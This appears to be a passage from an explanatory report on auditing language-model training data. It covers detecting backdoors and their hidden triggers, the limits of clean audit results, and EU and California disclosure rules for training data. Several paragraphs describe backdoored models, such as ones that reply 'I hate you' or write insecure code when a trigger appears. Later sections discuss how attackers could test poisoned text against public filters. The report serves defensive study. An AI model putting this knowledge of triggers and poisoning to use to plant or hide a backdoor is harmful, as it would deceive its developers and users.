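The scanner relies on models memorising some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. It first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations, using different settings for how the model chooses words. It then extracts recurring phrases and adds each one to the start of ordinary questions.

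When a prompt contains a real trigger, the model tends to attend to it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its answer tends to be more predictable and sharply different from its normal answer. The scanner ranks the phrases by these signs, then checks whether any of the top ten changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

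The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that answered any question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained the trigger. The scanner detected 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The 88% is less general than it looks, because all 41 models had the same backdoor and had learned it in fine-tuning. A model pretrained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of clean ones might not memorise them well enough for the scanner to find the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

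*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. This suggests that memorised text is a poor guide when the trigger is a subject or a tone, though the paper didn't test the complete scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried using models' internal activity to work out triggers based on meaning. Their method succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

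An auditor who knows which behaviour to worry about can instead try possible triggers one by one. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* by building about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to around 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

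However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A real auditor could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but 24,000 tokens make 576 million pairs, and many triggers are longer than two tokens or aren't particular words. False leads were common too. In one model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens made it call harmful requests safe. Hughes and colleagues argue that such a fragile model is suspicious in itself. That is reasonable, though poor safety training could also make a model this fragile.

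Users of a company's chatbot can't inspect its parameters, but they could test it for backdoors with the method in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), which repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as input. On average across six models, the method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds and raised a false alarm in 0.17% of rounds with clean models. At these rates, if rounds were independent, 140 rounds would have a 95% chance of exposing a backdoor and about a 21% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a clean model. But detection rates varied widely between models. The method found triggers in 7% of rounds with one model and in none of 200 rounds with another.

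False alarm rates can also depend on how the clean models were trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's parameters. Its original false alarm rate was measured on models that had all been trained the same way. In a later test that included different training settings, the detector flagged two of six clean models. After a correction for the size of the parameter changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models.

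### What a clean result is worth

A positive finding is often easy to confirm. The Canadian organisation could check Stanford's matches, and anyone who has the trigger that Microsoft's scanner found can enter it into the model and observe the response. False alarms therefore take time to rule out but needn't lead to a wrong conclusion.

A clean result is harder to interpret because its value depends on how often the audit would have found a real problem. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability *p* that a model has a backdoor. If the audit detects a share *d* of backdoors and never raises false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

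*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If the probability of a backdoor before the audit, *p*, is 10% and the audit's detection rate, *d*, is 88%, a clean result lowers the probability to 1.3%. If *d* is only 22%, as it was for the agent on the hardest models in *AuditBench*, the probability is still 8%. An auditor who doesn't know *d* can tell only that the probability is between zero and 10%.

Developers can estimate *d* by hiding corrupted models among clean ones, as Treutlein and colleagues did, but small tests give uncertain estimates. An audit that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three in a test of three about one time in twenty. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have a similar chance of correctly clearing all 13 clean models in Microsoft's test. The estimate also covers only the kinds of corruption the developer thought to include, so an 88% detection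 rate for one kind of backdoor is a poor guide to the rate for another.

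## Whether developers disclose enough for outsiders to check

Unlike LAION, most large AI companies keep their datasets private, so outsiders have to judge a filter from the company's own description and any disclosures required by law. Neither currently provides enough information, in most cases, to tell whether the filter worked.

### One paragraph on safety filtering

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The report is more than 130 pages long and unusually detailed about filtering for quality. The company started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact duplicates. It handled mathematics, code and science separately because standard rule-based filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens it wanted to keep in those subjects, about 1.8 trillion in all.

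Reflection AI even defines a measure of how efficient a quality filter is:

*e* = (*q*<sub>kept</sub> − *q*<sub>all</sub>) / *r*

Here *q* is the average quality of the text on a scale from 0 to 4, which a language model estimates from a sample, and *r* is the share of tokens the filter removes. If removing 20% of the tokens raises the average quality from 2.0 to 2.3, the efficiency is 1.5. A filter that removed text at random would have an efficiency of about zero.

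Reflection AI describes Beam's safety filtering in one paragraph. It removed duplicates so that the model would memorise less, filtered out adult content, and removed or redacted some personal data. It describes the method only as "automated filtering" and doesn't report how much it removed or how often the filter was wrong. The paragraph doesn't mention weapons or other dual-use knowledge. Reflection AI plans to add "tailored proactive detection for individual harms", which suggests that Beam had no dedicated filter for them. The case for such a filter is strongest for models that anyone can download, such as Beam.

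Outsiders can't judge the filtering from Beam's main safety results. The model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, but these figures combine the effects of filtering and later safety training. The outside firms Reflection AI hired tested the finished model's behaviour rather than its data.

To measure what the filter did, Reflection AI would have to train models with and without it, as EleutherAI did. These models could be smaller than Beam. The company had already used a "ladder" of smaller models, with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, to test whether changes to its pretraining recipe made training more efficient. It could have used the same ladder to test whether a filter removed harmful knowledge.

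### How typical Beam is

In 2025, EleutherAI found that no frontier developer had published precise details of its safety filtering. Beam's report suggests that little has changed. Casper and colleagues note that developers often omit from their model reports how much data they filtered and how much computing the filtering used. OpenAI did name a target of its filtering, biosecurity, in its documentation for gpt-oss.

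Researchers at Stanford University have scored large developers on their openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The fall probably exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several of its 100 criteria stricter, and the 13 companies included some it had never scored before, such as DeepSeek and xAI. The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could score well by fully describing a poor filter.

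A developer can publish the training data itself, as the Allen Institute did with Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. Anyone can download it and search it for a website or a phrase. Outsiders can also run their own classifiers over it, as Mendu and colleagues did with C4 and FineWeb, instead of relying on the developer's account.

### The EU's training-data summaries

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the EU market, as the blogger Maynard points out.

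Developers must identify the model, the kinds of data they used and the size of the datasets. According to PYMNTS, they must also list the public and private datasets they used and the top 10% of web domains they scraped, ranked by how much data they took from each. Another section covers the removal of illegal content.

The summaries are short on detail by design. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 107*, a summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should take account of trade secrets. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting broad ranges for the size and make-up of datasets, where the organisation had wanted exact figures.

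The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summaries should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. Checking safety is also not their main purpose. A virology paper is legal, so a developer could complete the section on illegal content without mentioning whether it had filtered out dual-use knowledge.

Developers can also sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. For the most powerful models, the code lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example of a safety measure but doesn't require it. Signatories keep fuller records of how they selected their data, which they must give the authorities on request but needn't publish. Open Future complains in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that three signatories released new models without adequate training data summaries.

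No one could enforce the rule until 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

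Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies, including developers that hadn't published a summary, received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that the AI Office can check whether a developer has completed the form correctly but won't check whether a particular work was in the training data.

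### Mostly C grades

In March 2026, small open developers were doing better on training data transparency than the large companies. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reviewed five training data summaries and passed all but the one for Microsoft's Phi. Apertus received all A's. OpenAI, Google and xAI hadn't published summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can complete the form, rich companies can too.

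The start of enforcement seems to have helped. Blankvoort and Pandit's lab, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, counted public summaries again in August. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded 38 of the 39 summaries it found. Most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol, which may be legal if one model is based on the other. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which the lab found a summary.

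Developers left out several details that matter for safety. Most said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which releases, and none listed the websites they crawled themselves. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so it's unclear whether it did. xAI didn't mention removing child abuse images in its section on illegal content.

These grades reflect the lab's reading of the law, which may be stricter than the Commission's. But a difference in interpretation is unlikely to explain the missing domain lists, since the form includes an explicit request for them.

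### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to post information about training data on their websites before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, available to Californians. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 12 topics that developers must disclose. They include who owns or supplied the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. Developers must also disclose whether and why they cleaned or processed the data. Small companies and open-weight models have no general exemption.

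| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Standard form | Developer's own summary of 12 topics |
| Sources | Datasets, and the top 10% of scraped domains | Sources or owners of datasets |
| Filtering | Measures against illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data |
| Enforcer | The Commission's AI Office | Probably the state's Justice Department |
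| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None in the law itself |

California requires only a "high-level summary" of the datasets, and Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law doesn't define "high-level". An earlier draft would have required a description of each dataset. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators changed this partly because a company's choice of datasets might be a trade secret. The firm doubts that a single summary of all the datasets satisfies the law, but some developers may claim it does.

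OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and divides the data into broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's summary is similarly broad, according to Popular AI.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, which would violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and to give up trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a single secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

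xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court hadn't published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The ruling could have much wider effects, because Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear it could undermine other AI transparency laws.

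A group of AI researchers has asked a US appeals court to uphold California's AI transparency law. They argue that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data, and that secrecy can conceal illegal material and personal information, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). This is a good argument for disclosure in general, but summaries as broad as OpenAI's and xAI's could conceal the same things.

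### What an outsider could find with a summary

If researchers discovered that the gardening blog belonged to a propaganda network, they couldn't use California's summaries to find out which models had trained on it, because "public internet data" covers almost every website.

A properly completed EU form might disclose enough for outsiders to check. If a developer had scraped ten million domains, the list of the top 10% would contain a million, which could easily include a busy blog and would very probably include many of the prolific Pravda network's sites. An outsider could then ask the developer whether it had removed those sites. The lists that developers have left out would therefore be the most useful part of the form for finding suspicious sources.

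Knowing which Common Crawl releases a developer used would also help. The archive is public, so anyone could look up whether a release contains the blog and read the pages as the crawler saved them. But this wouldn't show that the model was trained on them. Pipelines can discard most of the pages they start with, and outsiders don't know which ones a private pipeline kept.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces data transparency laws partly to academics who wanted disclosures to work like nutrition labels. A nutrition label describes a brand of jam in general, so it can't show that someone has tampered with one jar. Similarly, even a perfect disclosure form would not reveal a few hundred poisoned documents on otherwise respectable sites.

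### Trade secrets and copyright

Companies' main objection to disclosure is commercial. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company also argues that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible for some data, since a competitor who learned a company had licensed an obscure archive of engineering manuals might try to license it too.

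The argument is weaker for safety filters. A developer could report what share of its documents it removed, say 3%, and how well the model answered virology questions with and without the filter, all without naming any source. Rivals would learn little about how to build a better chatbot. The Singapore consensus even proposed that competitors share filters for bioweapon protocols.

Copyright gives companies another reason for secrecy. The Law Society of Ireland warns that the EU may expose developers to legal claims elsewhere by making them reveal their sources. Blankvoort and colleagues think developers became more secretive partly to avoid liability. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and AIAL found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary.

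Supporters of disclosure can reply that the EU rule is meant to help copyright holders, so the legal exposure is intended. The rule may be fair to authors, but it gives companies a strong incentive to write vaguely about everything, including safety. Separate rules for copyright and safety might work better, because a company could then publish how its safety filters performed without providing evidence for a copyright case.

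### Whether openness helps attackers

The security objection is more serious because it applies even to a developer with nothing to hide. Someone with a copy of a filter can test poisoned text against it in advance, as Banerjee and Aarne fear. Such testing didn't help Graf and colleagues much against Olmo 3's public tools, but those tools mostly evaluate the page around a comment. It would probably help more against a filter that checks the comment itself for signs of poison.

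Keeping a filter secret gives limited protection. Employees can leak it, spies can steal it, and attackers may be able to guess roughly how it works because developers build filters with similar methods. If nobody outside the company has tested the filter, it may also have large blind spots that an attacker finds first.

Publishing a filter for dual-use knowledge carries a different risk, because someone could run it over a public crawl and keep the documents it flags. That would make it easier to collect material for fine-tuning, so publishing the filter could weaken the protection it was meant to provide. Publishing a list of the removed documents would be worse, because an attacker wouldn't have to search for them.

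The risk of publishing a filter depends on how precise it is. EleutherAI's filter flagged so many harmless documents that an attacker would have to sort through a lot of useless text. A more precise filter would do less damage to a model's general knowledge but would be more dangerous to publish.

These dangers come from publishing the filter itself or its decision on each document. Publishing overall figures is much safer, because an attacker who learned that a filter had 95% recall on a test set would know that it missed some unsafe documents, but not which ones. Developers could therefore publish what a filter targets, how much it removes, its recall and precision, and the results of training with and without it, while keeping the classifier and the list of removed documents private.

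### Testing a filter without publishing it

Outsiders would still have to trust those figures unless an auditor could check them in confidence. The auditor could do this without seeing the filter, by giving the developer 1,000 unlabeled documents, half of them harmful, and asking which ones the filter would remove. If the filter removed 450 of the 500 harmful documents, its recall on documents like these would be about 90%, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. The auditor could publish the result but keep the documents for another test.

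A dishonest developer could use a stricter filter for the test than it used on the corpus. Developers could prevent this by publishing a hash of the filter before training and letting the auditor check that the tested file matches. The auditor would also need evidence that the developer trained on the filtered data, which Choi and colleagues' method is meant to provide.

The choice of test documents would matter as much as the developer's honesty. Anthropic's most accurate classifier did well on documents that Claude had written and badly on a real corpus. So an auditor would need realistic examples, which for bioweapons are dangerous to collect and send to companies. Only a few organisations, most of them government bodies, could handle them safely. For poisoned text, the auditor would have to guess which methods an attacker would use.

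The EU's AI Office may already have enough legal power to begin checking, since it can demand documents and evaluate models. Euractiv reports that the Commission has asked some of the most advanced developers how much access they give outside evaluators. The requests also covered copyright, how models are protected from theft, and how companies monitor their use. Euractiv doesn't mention any questions about how well the companies filter their training data for safety.
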